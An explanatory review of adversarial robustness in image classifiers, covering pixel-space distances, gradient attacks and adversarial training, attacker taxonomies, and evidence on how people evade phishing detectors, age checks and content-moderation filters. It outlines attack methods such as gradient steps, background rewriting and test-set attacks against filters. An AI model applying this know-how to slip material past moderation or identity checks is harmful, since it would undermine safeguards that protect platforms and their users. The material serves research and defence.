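# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Changes That Preserve Content, and the Geometry of Image Data

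## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust, and how is the distance between images measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with adjustable settings called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. Loosely, a classifier is robust if its label stays correct when someone changes a picture without changing what it shows. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone darkens it or draws a line across one corner, and people recognize the cat with little effort.

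Since 2013, many papers have studied how far classifiers fall short of this, mostly for alterations so small that a person would hardly notice them. To define "small" and what a classifier would need to get right, researchers treat images as points in space and errors as regions of that space.

### Images as points

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the common convention of scaling each value to between 0 and 1. Listed in a row, these numbers are the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The point lies in a space with one dimension for every number in the image. Colour images need three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so their spaces have three times as many dimensions.

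Three collections of images recur throughout this literature. MNIST, available from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, and so a point in a space of 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. Many classifiers take in ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 dimensions.

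Every possible image of a given size is a point in such a space, and most of these images look like television static.

### Three ways to measure a change

Once images are points, the difference between two of them is a list of numbers v, one for each coordinate, and there are several ways to boil that list down to a single size. The usual family is the ℓp distance, (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three members of the family matter here:

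- ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ at all. (It is a limiting case, since the formula breaks down at p = 0.) In a colour image, a pixel counts once if any of its three values has changed.
- ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up, take the square root.
- ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, whatever happens to the other values.

Take a grey image of only four pixels, and two ways of altering it.

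| | Pixel values | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | | | |
| Change A | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Change B | 0.45, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Change A moves the second pixel by 0.3 and the third by 0.4, so its ℓ2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Change B moves all four pixels by 0.25, so its ℓ2 distance is also √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5. The two changes are equal in ℓ2, but A is larger in ℓ∞ and B is larger in ℓ0. A claim that a classifier withstands "small" changes therefore means little unless it includes a distance measure and a limit. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the farthest an attacker may move an image in a given test. The images within the budget form a ball around the original, although in ℓ∞ this ball has the shape of a cube.

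The ℓ2 distance also depends on the number of dimensions, n. If every coordinate moves by ε, the distance is ε√n. A shift of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness, is hard to see in a photograph. If every value shifts by that amount, the ℓ2 distance is 0.06 in the four-pixel image, 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

None of these distances matches human perception very well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet for most images the change is large in any ℓp distance, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Goodfellow (2018) gives an example from MNIST in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Excluding the digit 1, the closest pair of digits from different classes in ℓ2 distance was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart.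 A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel was still plainly a 4, but it was 4.8 from the original. Goodfellow prefers ℓ∞ for this purpose because it ranks the noise as the smaller change, at 0.3 compared with at least 0.76 for a change of digit. But the noise in this example is spread over the whole image, and a single thick pen stroke in the background would have an ℓ∞ distance close to 1.

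### Errors, and who decides what counts as one

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to every point in the space, so even static gets a label. Calling a label wrong requires a standard for what is right. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define this standard as a labelling oracle, an ideal judge that gives each image its true class, or a "garbage class" if it belongs to none of the k classes. No such judge exists, so they used a panel of people in their experiments and counted the class of an altered digit as changed only when about 70% of the panel agreed on a new label.

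The error set, E, is the set of all inputs that the classifier labels wrongly by this standard. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes several kinds of robustness in terms of this one set. Different tests of a classifier give different information about where E lies.

The most familiar test is to count the mistakes a classifier makes on images that were not used in training. The fraction it gets wrong is the test error. If the test images are a random sample from some source, the test error estimates μ(E), the probability that a new image from that source falls in the error set. This probability is an average over the source, so it measures how often mistakes happen by chance.

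An attacker who can change an image x by a distance of up to ε can cause an error if d(x, E), the distance from x to the nearest error, is at most ε. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) compares the chance that a random image is an error with the average distance from a random image to the nearest error. Both can be small at once. Similarly, drain covers take up a tiny fraction of a city's ground, yet nearly every front door is a short walk from one.

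The second kind of measure takes the worst case over changes to each image, but then averages over images. A classifier that does well on it may still have a few images that any attacker can make it misclassify.

Robustness is also hard to measure, because finding a neural network's nearest error exactly is in general computationally intractable. Testers instead attack each test image as hard as they can within the budget and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. A weak attack can overstate this share. In 2016 a defence called defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built better attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, unless a mathematical proof shows that no error lies within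 the budget.

Testers take a second shortcut by assuming that each altered image keeps the original's label, rather than having a panel judge every one. They pick ε small enough to make this assumption safe. Goodfellow insists that the budget was always meant to preserve the label, not to hide changes from the human eye. On his account, ε should be as large as it can be without the class changing, so that the test covers as much of the space as possible.

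### Searching for errors and training against them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew wide attention to the gap between the two kinds of error in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They showed that hardly perceptible changes could make a network mislabel images it had classified correctly, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar attack at about the same time. The term "adversarial example" has since widened to cover any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, even if it isn't close to an ordinary image.

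One small network misclassified 1.64% of MNIST test digits. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel caused no errors on the training images, but changes found by deliberate search, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, made the network misclassify all of them. So there were misclassified images close to the training images, in directions that random noise almost never takes.

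Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is badly wrong. In the search, an attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, in which the attacker computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by exactly ε, upward where the entry is positive and downward where it is negative.

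Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this one-step attack works by starting with a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, then moving each of the n values by ε in the direction that hurts the classifier shifts the total by ε × m × n. If ε and m are both 0.01, the total moves by 0.08 with 784 values and by 15 with 150,528 values, though each value barely changes in either case. They argue that neural networks, though more complicated, behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply, and the success of the attack is evidence for this.

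Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack that became standard, takes many smaller steps. If a step carries the image outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest point inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly all alike. This gave them some confidence that gradient search was not missing inputs with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could still exist.

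The same search supplies the best-known defence. In adversarial training, each round of training has two parts. First, attack the current network on a batch of training images. Then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions, keeping the original labels. The next round needs fresh attacks, because the network has changed. In symbols, with parameters θ, loss L and change δ, the procedure looks for

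min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image and y its label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiments on MNIST, one type of network mislabelled about 1% of unaltered test images but 89.4% after the one-step attack with ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞ distance. Adversarial training reduced the error rate under attack to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size had little effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Mądry and colleagues later replaced the single step with the many-step search, and this version of the method is still used. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

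Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the network, and NIST calls an attacker with this knowledge "white-box". A "black-box" attacker can at most send images to the network and read its outputs. Such an attacker can also make images that fool a substitute network and hope that they fool the real one too.

### The data manifold

Test images come from a very small part of pixel space. Random pixel values practically never produce a digit, let alone a photograph. Many researchers also suppose that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a thin, curved region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) illustrates this with handwritten digits, where moving along one digit's manifold gives rotated or shifted versions of it, while crossing to another manifold can change the digit.

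Imagine a gently crumpled sheet of paper hanging in a room. Each point on the sheet is a natural image, and the points in the air around it are images that no camera would produce. The sheet has two dimensions and the room has three, so the only way to leave the sheet is to move off one side or the other. Pixel space would have vastly more directions that lead off the manifold. If twenty numbers were enough to describe any handwritten digit (a figure chosen only for illustration), the manifold of digit images would have 20 dimensions in a pixel space of 784. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the difference, here 764, the codimension, and they argue that a high codimension gives an attacker many directions in which to look for errors.

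The image manifold is a hypothesis, and researchers dispute whether adversarial examples lie on it or off it. Recent theory still uses the hypothesis as a working assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the mathematics of deep learning, suggests that real data may be closer to a structured manifold than to the uniform high-dimensional sphere for which theorists can prove the cleanest results. If the hypothesis is right, ordinary testing is limited because test images come only from the manifold. A classifier could have zero test error and still be wrong almost everywhere off the manifold, even at points where people could easily name what they see.

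Gilmer, Adams and colleagues describe an attacker who receives a random image and may change it in any way that preserves its content. A picture of a particular person, for example, must still clearly show that person. Around any image x there is therefore a set of altered images in which people see the same content. Some lie within any reasonable ε of x, and others lie very far away. Robust accuracy at a budget ε covers only the near ones, so a classifier with perfect robust accuracy could still be fooled by a content-preserving change that moves an image farther than ε.

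## Which attackers must keep changes small, and which must only keep the content?

Changes that move an image farther than ε matter for security only if real attackers would make them. By 2018, many papers had proposed defences against small changes, and many of them gave security as a reason. In more than fifty of these papers, the attacker receives a random test image and may move it by up to ε in some ℓp distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked that year for working products whose attackers would have to follow those rules.

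### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by which images they can give the classifier. Some must start from a particular image, while others can choose or create one. Attackers also differ in what people must see in the final image.

| What the attacker supplies | Starts from a given image? | Limit on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Yes | People cannot tell it from the original | None found |
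| Content-preserving change | Yes | People still see the same content | Pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | No | It looks genuine to people | Face recognition with guards present |
| Content-constrained input | No | It carries some required content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | No | None | Stolen phone |

In the piracy example, someone restreams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and has to get it past software that compares streams with the original. The pirate can't substitute a different match, so the starting point is fixed. But the viewers want the stream to get through, and will tolerate obvious changes to the picture as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates were already altering streams to evade detection in 2018, commonly with large, visible changes.

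The same rule applies to someone who harasses another person by posting intimate pictures of them on social media. The victim must remain recognizable for the attack to succeed. The people who see the picture are bystanders, and they don't have to believe it is unaltered.

A troll who wants to get any banned picture onto the site has more freedom, because the troll can try another picture if the filter stops the first. This is a content-constrained attack, and so is spam. A spammer needs the advertisement to reach the reader and often makes the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

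In the face-recognition example, a site has banned a group of people. Cameras compare every visitor with stored pictures of the group, while guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the faces. A banned person can use any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. It can differ from their real face by any amount, since nobody at the site sees that face undisguised. Without guards, the attack would be unconstrained, as it is for a thief alone with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. The thief can hold anything up to the camera.

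Who moves first also matters. If attackers choose a method first, the defender can collect their images and train on them, and Goodfellow expects the defender usually to win. Defence papers mostly study the case that is harder for the defender, who must commit to a classifier before the attacker looks for its weaknesses. In real contests such as spam filtering, each side repeatedly responds to the other. A social media site might also close an account after its first banned picture, so assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited attempts may be too pessimistic.

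### The search for an attacker who must go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of an attacker who must make the changed image indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often prefer subtle changes because they can then deny the attack more easily or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different image.

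The most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered so slightly that people notice nothing while self-driving cars misread it. An attacker who wants cars to crash doesn't need the change to be subtle. They could use stickers or scratches, or, more easily, put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars must already cope with signs that the wind has blown over and junctions where a sign is missing, so their designers can't rely on perfect sign detection. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questions whether a detector would be better if it resisted invisible changes but misread more ordinary signs.

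Two other examples fail because people check the classifier's work. Suppose a driver makes an invisible change to a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. A person reviews the photograph after a misreading, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people as well. Similarly, if an invisible change makes a machine read a cheque as a larger sum, a bank teller will see the original sum and the bank will reverse the payment.

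Visual ad-blockers, which look for ads in the image of a web page as displayed on screen, may be an exception. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) replied to Gilmer's group that the small-change rules are "entirely appropriate" here. An advertising network has to get a specific ad past the blocker and cannot keep drawing new ads until one slips through. The blocker runs on the user's own computer, so the network can download it and study it in full. The network also wants users not to notice the attack. In the paper's experiments, barely perceptible changes to ads, ad labels and other page content fooled all seven visual detectors, with success rates of 100%.

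This is the best candidate for a real attacker who must keep changes small, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A user who never sees the original ad can't compare it with the altered one, so the rule may be closer to "non-suspicious" than to "indistinguishable". The experiments were also demonstrations by researchers. In the evasion already under way, Facebook kept rewriting the hidden page code behind its "Sponsored" label. Those changes were also invisible to users, but they didn't alter the picture.

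### Attacks that change nothing

Gilmer and colleagues propose a simple check on any set of rules, which they call the test set attack. The attacker submits an ordinary image unaltered and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because each had some test error.

The cost of the attack follows from the error rate. Suppose that a fraction μ of the images an attacker could use are errors, and that the attacker draws them independently. The average number of attempts before a success is then 1/μ, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

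1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ.

With a test error of 5%, for example, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average and has a 64% chance of success within 20. If a defence against small changes raises the test error to 13%, the average falls to about eight attempts, and the chance of success within 20 rises to 94%. (Both error rates are invented for illustration.)

Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences raised test error, and conclude that these defences made the classifier more vulnerable to the test set attack than it was with no defence. They recommend assuming that any rise in test error makes a system less secure, unless a paper shows why the intended use can tolerate it.

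The strength of this argument depends on the attacker. A troll with a thousand banned pictures has a thousand chances to get one past the classifier, but someone who must post one particular picture has only one chance, and has to start changing the picture if the classifier recognizes it. Limiting attempts also weakens the attack. If a site bans accounts after one failure, the attacker needs a new account after each failed attempt.

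People with no special training can easily find ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong. *Not Hotdog* was a popular phone app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog. Its users searched for mistakes for fun and posted them on Twitter. The app misclassified pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone, among others.

Image filters still make such errors often enough for the attack to matter. Xie et al. (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, tested classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, that can screen the output of image generators. Depending on the classifier and the type of content, they missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in a dataset. If an attacker's pictures resembled that dataset, the average number of attempts would be between about 24 and three, with no alteration at all. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and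 stronger models have since replaced it.)

### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his four co-authors about test error and set out his own view in a subsection of Gilmer and colleagues' paper. His co-authors argue that if nobody knows what limits the attacker faces, a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the allowed inputs can only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that this volume rarely matters, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, work on many models and work every time.

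A classifier could have a small volume of errors and still be very easy to attack. For example, the one-step gradient attack produces a single altered image for each image and each ε. A single point has no volume, so an attacker sampling the space at random would never hit it. Yet the attack finds an error with high probability against most undefended classifiers.

In a keynote lecture earlier that year, Goodfellow listed properties that test error does not measure but that make one classifier safer than another with the same volume of errors. For example, the safer classifier might be less confident when it is wrong, or its errors might be harder to find. It might also vary its answers at random, so that an attacker who has found a mistake cannot rely on sending the same image again.

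Goodfellow would therefore accept some extra test error if attacks are frequent enough. Let c be the accuracy that a defence loses on ordinary images, g the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. The defence raises overall accuracy when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, or in other words when

p > c / (c + g).

The threshold was 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing, an ImageNet defence of that year, so its gain under attack was about thirteen times its loss on ordinary images. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that attackers are no more likely to target the weaker model. It also relies on the measured accuracy under attack, which a better attack could lower.

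The two sides differ mainly over how attackers search. Test error is a reasonable guide to how soon attackers will succeed if they try inputs more or less at random, because their success then depends on the share of those inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It is a poor guide if they compute gradients or copy a trick that someone else has found. Attackers can also combine random trial with copying, since one person may find an error by chance that thousands then reuse.

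Goodfellow also defends small bounded changes as a research problem, though not as a model of real attacks. One slide in his lecture is headed "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball", where the norm ball is the set of images within the budget. He calls small bounded changes a "toy game" and compares them to the fruit fly in genetics, which is worth studying because it is convenient. They are convenient because testers can reuse the original labels instead of paying people to judge every attacked image.

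Researchers hoped that a simple method would win the toy game and also do well on images that are hard to score. By mid-2018 that had not happened. The best defences came from training classifiers directly for the score, and they did not protect against other kinds of change. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, a digit classifier that had resisted changes within its ℓ∞ limit got every image wrong when the attacker could alter the background freely.

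All five authors could agree that small changes are worth studying as a question about how networks learn. They object to papers that claim a gain in security without describing a plausible attacker. As a better model, they point to a spam filter whose designers started from a trick spammers were using, deliberately misspelling suspicious words, and built the filter to withstand it. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it addressed a real attack at the time.

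A blog post on the dispute, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), compares the field to someone who searches for lost keys only under the streetlight. It advises preparing first for many internet trolls who try silly things to see what happens, and only later for a skilled opponent who manipulates the network.

### How people evade deployed systems

Evidence from working systems mostly suggests that attackers don't bother with invisible changes. The most detailed evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals copy a company's web page to steal passwords. Some detectors look for a known brand's logo on a page whose address doesn't belong to that brand. The criminal needs visitors to trust the page, but visitors don't have the original beside it for comparison.

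*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines data from a security company's working phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which then went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. They also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

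Their explanation is that an attacker will use the easiest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A working system also surrounds its classifier with other checks. Facebook's spam defences, for instance, have several layers, and the outer ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries.

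This evidence may be biased. The 9,000 pages were those on which the detector was uncertain, so they exclude any page that fooled it completely. People also notice crude tricks more easily than invisible ones. The researchers answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published attacks that others had described as real-world cases. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, and others were the work of academics with no malicious intent.

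Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected a larger sample of about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 for *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran research detectors on the pages, then sorted 1,000 missed pages by hand for each of four detectors that compare logos.

| Detector | Missed pages with visible changes | Missed pages with a logo much like the real one |
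|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 64.9% |

Visible changes were more common for every detector except PhishZoo, which is a poor guide because it also flagged 94% of legitimate pages as phishing. Not all of these changes were attempts at evasion, since 19.4% of the pages Phishpedia missed simply had an outdated logo.

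The right-hand column is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these logos could be adversarial examples, because many scored just below the detector's threshold for a match. They compared 934 of them with genuine logos using a standard index of structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, and 868 had a similarity below 0.7. Most therefore differed perceptibly from the comparison logo, although the researchers had to guess which genuine logo each criminal had copied.

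The same group also made its own altered versions of 110 brands' logos and placed them on pages with misspelt web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the pages with the original logos, 58.8% of those with small computed changes and 53.0% of those with plainly visible changes. The visible changes lowered detection more, so a criminal would have had little reason to compute small ones.

More recent evidence supports this. *TraceScope* (2026) describes phishing pages that display no brand logo, and older visual detectors caught about 0% to 12% of them. Attackers don't make these pages by slightly altering existing ones, so the pages belong with spam among the content-constrained attacks.

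Reported evasions of face checks often did not use an altered photograph of the right person. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025) describes a user of the chat service Discord who reported passing its age check in July 2025 with the face of a video game character. This was an unconstrained attack, like that of the phone thief. Sims's *Kids are using fake mustaches, VPNs, and their parents' accounts* reports a later survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, in which about 32% admitted to getting around age checks. Most often they entered a false date of birth, which involves no image. One parent caught a 12-year-old painting on a moustache, and the software then estimated the child's age as 15. The change was visible but left the child recognizable. These checks estimate age, however, and systems that match a face to a particular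 person may fail in other ways.

The recent evidence on social media filters comes from tests, not from records of what users do. In *Seeing beyond the pixels*, the consultancy Thoughtworks reports that all 34 content-moderation tools it tested fell short on altered images whose content people could still make out. The changes did not need to be small.

Research on defences has only partly followed. *Adaptive Clustering of Robust Semantic Representations for Adversarial Image Purification* (Silva, Das and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to protect filters for illegal and adult images, but the method was designed to resist small, norm-bounded changes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) concerns software that recognizes copies of known images by comparing short codes computed from them. Its example is a user who downloads a picture, modifies it and uploads it again to escape a copyright or harmful-content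 check. The evaluation includes common image transformations, but the main attacker makes imperceptible changes, even though pirates and their audiences have no reason to need changes to be imperceptible.

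## Why must errors be removed beyond the distance to images of other classes?

A pirate whose viewers accept odd cropping or a wide border can move each frame a long way through pixel space. Gilmer and colleagues argued that this freedom changes what a secure classifier has to get right, and Tramèr and colleagues later made part of the reasoning precise. It goes as follows:

1. An attacker who only has to keep the content can use any content-preserving version of an image, so the classifier must label all of them correctly.
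2. Some of these versions lie farther from the original than the nearest image of another class does.
3. A classifier could therefore have no errors out to the distance of that nearest image and still be open to attack. Errors farther away matter too.
4. A ball large enough to hold the distant versions also holds images of other classes, which need different labels. No budget ε can therefore express the requirement, because "keep the same label everywhere within ε" is wrong for some of the images inside.

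The argument would fail if content-preserving changes were always smaller than the gaps between classes. Handwritten digits are simple enough that we can measure both distances.

### Changing everything except the digit

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance. By July 2018, nobody had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts. Gilmer's group imagined the network as the filter in their harassment example, with the rule that people must still clearly see the original digit.

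The attack first marks as foreground every pixel with a value above 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, counting steps along rows and columns. The attacker may change the remaining pixels, the background, in any way. The digit remains readable because its bright strokes and a narrow margin around them stay the same.

The network's accuracy under this attack was 0%. The altered images were so far from the originals in every ℓp distance that a ball of that radius around an original would contain images of other digits.

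A second attack draws a line across the digit at a random angle. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or its training data. They try new lines until one causes an error. The median number of attempts was six. If every line had the same chance of success, about one line in nine would fool the network.

Neither result was surprising, because the network had trained only against small ℓ∞ changes, and other researchers had already fooled it with changes that were small in other distances. The experiment shows that a network can do well against changes within a budget and still fail on every test image when the changes fall outside it, even if people can read all the altered digits. It doesn't show that the requirement is impossible to meet, since a network trained on digits with lines and cluttered backgrounds might well withstand both attacks.

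### How far a readable digit can move

Suppose that 500 of a digit's 784 pixels are black background, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.5, to a mid-grey. The ℓ2 distance is

√(500 × 0.5²) = √125 ≈ 11.2.

For each pair of different digits in MNIST, such as 3 and 8, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured the distance between the closest two training images, one of each digit. These distances ranged from 2.40 to 5.50 and averaged 4.18. Greying the background therefore moves an image more than twice as far as the gap between even the best-separated pair of classes.

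Instead of raising 500 pixels by half, an attacker could switch 125 pixels between black and white, which also gives an ℓ2 distance of √125. A much smaller distance is enough to turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to make a panel of people see a different digit, and the median number of pixels changed in the successful cases was 25. A pixel can change by at most 1, so changing 25 pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of at most 5.

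Shifting a digit sideways also changes the image by a large ℓ2 distance. If a sharp-edged vertical white stroke is 20 pixels tall, moving it by one pixel turns 20 pixels black on one side and 20 pixels white on the other, so the distance is √40, or about 6.3. Real MNIST strokes have softer edges, which reduces the distance. For example, if the brightness across the stroke runs 0.5, 1, 0.5, the distance is √20, or about 4.5, still well above 2.40.

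The most extreme case is inverting every pixel of a digit drawn only in pure black and white. The result is a black digit on a white background, which people read just as easily. Gilmer and colleagues mention inversion as another change that would fool a classifier not trained for it. The inverted image is at the opposite corner of pixel space, at a distance of 28 from the original. No image is farther away, so a ball around the original that reaches the inverted image contains every possible image.

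| Change to a digit | Same digit? | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 500 background pixels by 0.5 | Yes | 500 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Shift a sharp stroke sideways by one pixel | Yes | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Invert a pure black-and-white digit | Yes | 784 | 28 | 1 |
| Go from one training digit to another, at the closest pair | No | 44 | 2.40 | 0.737 |

The last row comes from Park and colleagues' measurements, and the other rows are calculated. Switching distance measures doesn't help, because every column has at least one change that keeps the digit but is larger than the gap between classes. In ℓ∞ distance, turning a single background pixel from black to white is enough to exceed the gap, because a ball of radius 1 covers the whole space.

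Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) also measured the distances between MNIST classes in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. The distances ranged from 3.03 to 10.18 in ℓ2, and the grey background changes an image by more than the largest of them.

Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. They then added random noise of the same size to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. A budget of 19 allows both changes, although only the first should change the label. Any collection with small objects will contain such cases, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

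### A distance that would work

These examples suggest looking for a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues define what it would have to do. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. In symbols, whenever x and x₁ have the same true label and x₂ has a different one,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

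With such a distance, a tester could draw a ball around any image that took in every image of the same class and no image of another. With any other distance, there are images for which no ball works. To see why, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image x₁ shows the same content as x but lies at least as far away as the nearest image of another class, x₂. The tester now has two options:

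- A budget below ε\*(x) keeps x₂ out of the ball but also leaves out x₁. The classifier can pass the test and still get x₁ wrong.
- A budget large enough to include x₁ also includes x₂. A classifier that passes the test gives x₂ the same label as x, which is wrong.

Choosing a separate budget for each image doesn't solve this, because ε\*(x) already belongs to a single image.

Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the customary budgets. They found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. The choice of budget can reverse a comparison between defences. Among four defences for CIFAR-10, adversarial training had the lowest error rate under attack at ε = 1/255 (38%) but the highest at ε = 8/255 (92%).

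One recommendation is to plot the error rate for every budget instead of picking one. This makes the choice of budget less arbitrary, but the plot still counts every change of label as a mistake. A perfect classifier would score badly at large budgets because it would correctly give new labels to images that had turned into something else.

### Building the distance is as hard as the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, in the sense that anyone who has one can easily construct the other.

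With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, one labelled example of each digit is enough to classify every new image correctly. The classifier measures the new image's distance to each of the ten examples and copies the label of the nearest. This label is always correct because, under an aligned distance, an image is closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class.

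Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned because images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes.

Ordinary pixel distances fall far short of this standard. Park and colleagues gave each test image the label of the nearest training image in ℓ2 distance, which would always be correct if the distance were aligned. It was correct for 96.9% of MNIST digits but only 35.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with 50,000 training images to compare against instead of ten. (Guessing would give 10%.) In ℓ∞ distance, which most robustness tests on CIFAR-10 use, the figure for CIFAR-10 was 18.2%.

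The result makes testing circular, because checking that a classifier is right on every content-preserving version of an image requires knowing which altered images still have the same content. A program that could always tell would already solve the classification problem, so the classifier under test would be unnecessary. A blog note on Gilmer and colleagues' paper makes the same point informally when it raises the question of whether defining the right set of changes for a human observer is any easier than working out how that observer recognizes things.

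Gilmer and colleagues encountered a practical version of this problem. Some of the best automatic measures of whether two pictures look alike are deep neural networks, so a tester who relied on one would be using a neural network to judge whether neural networks are robust.

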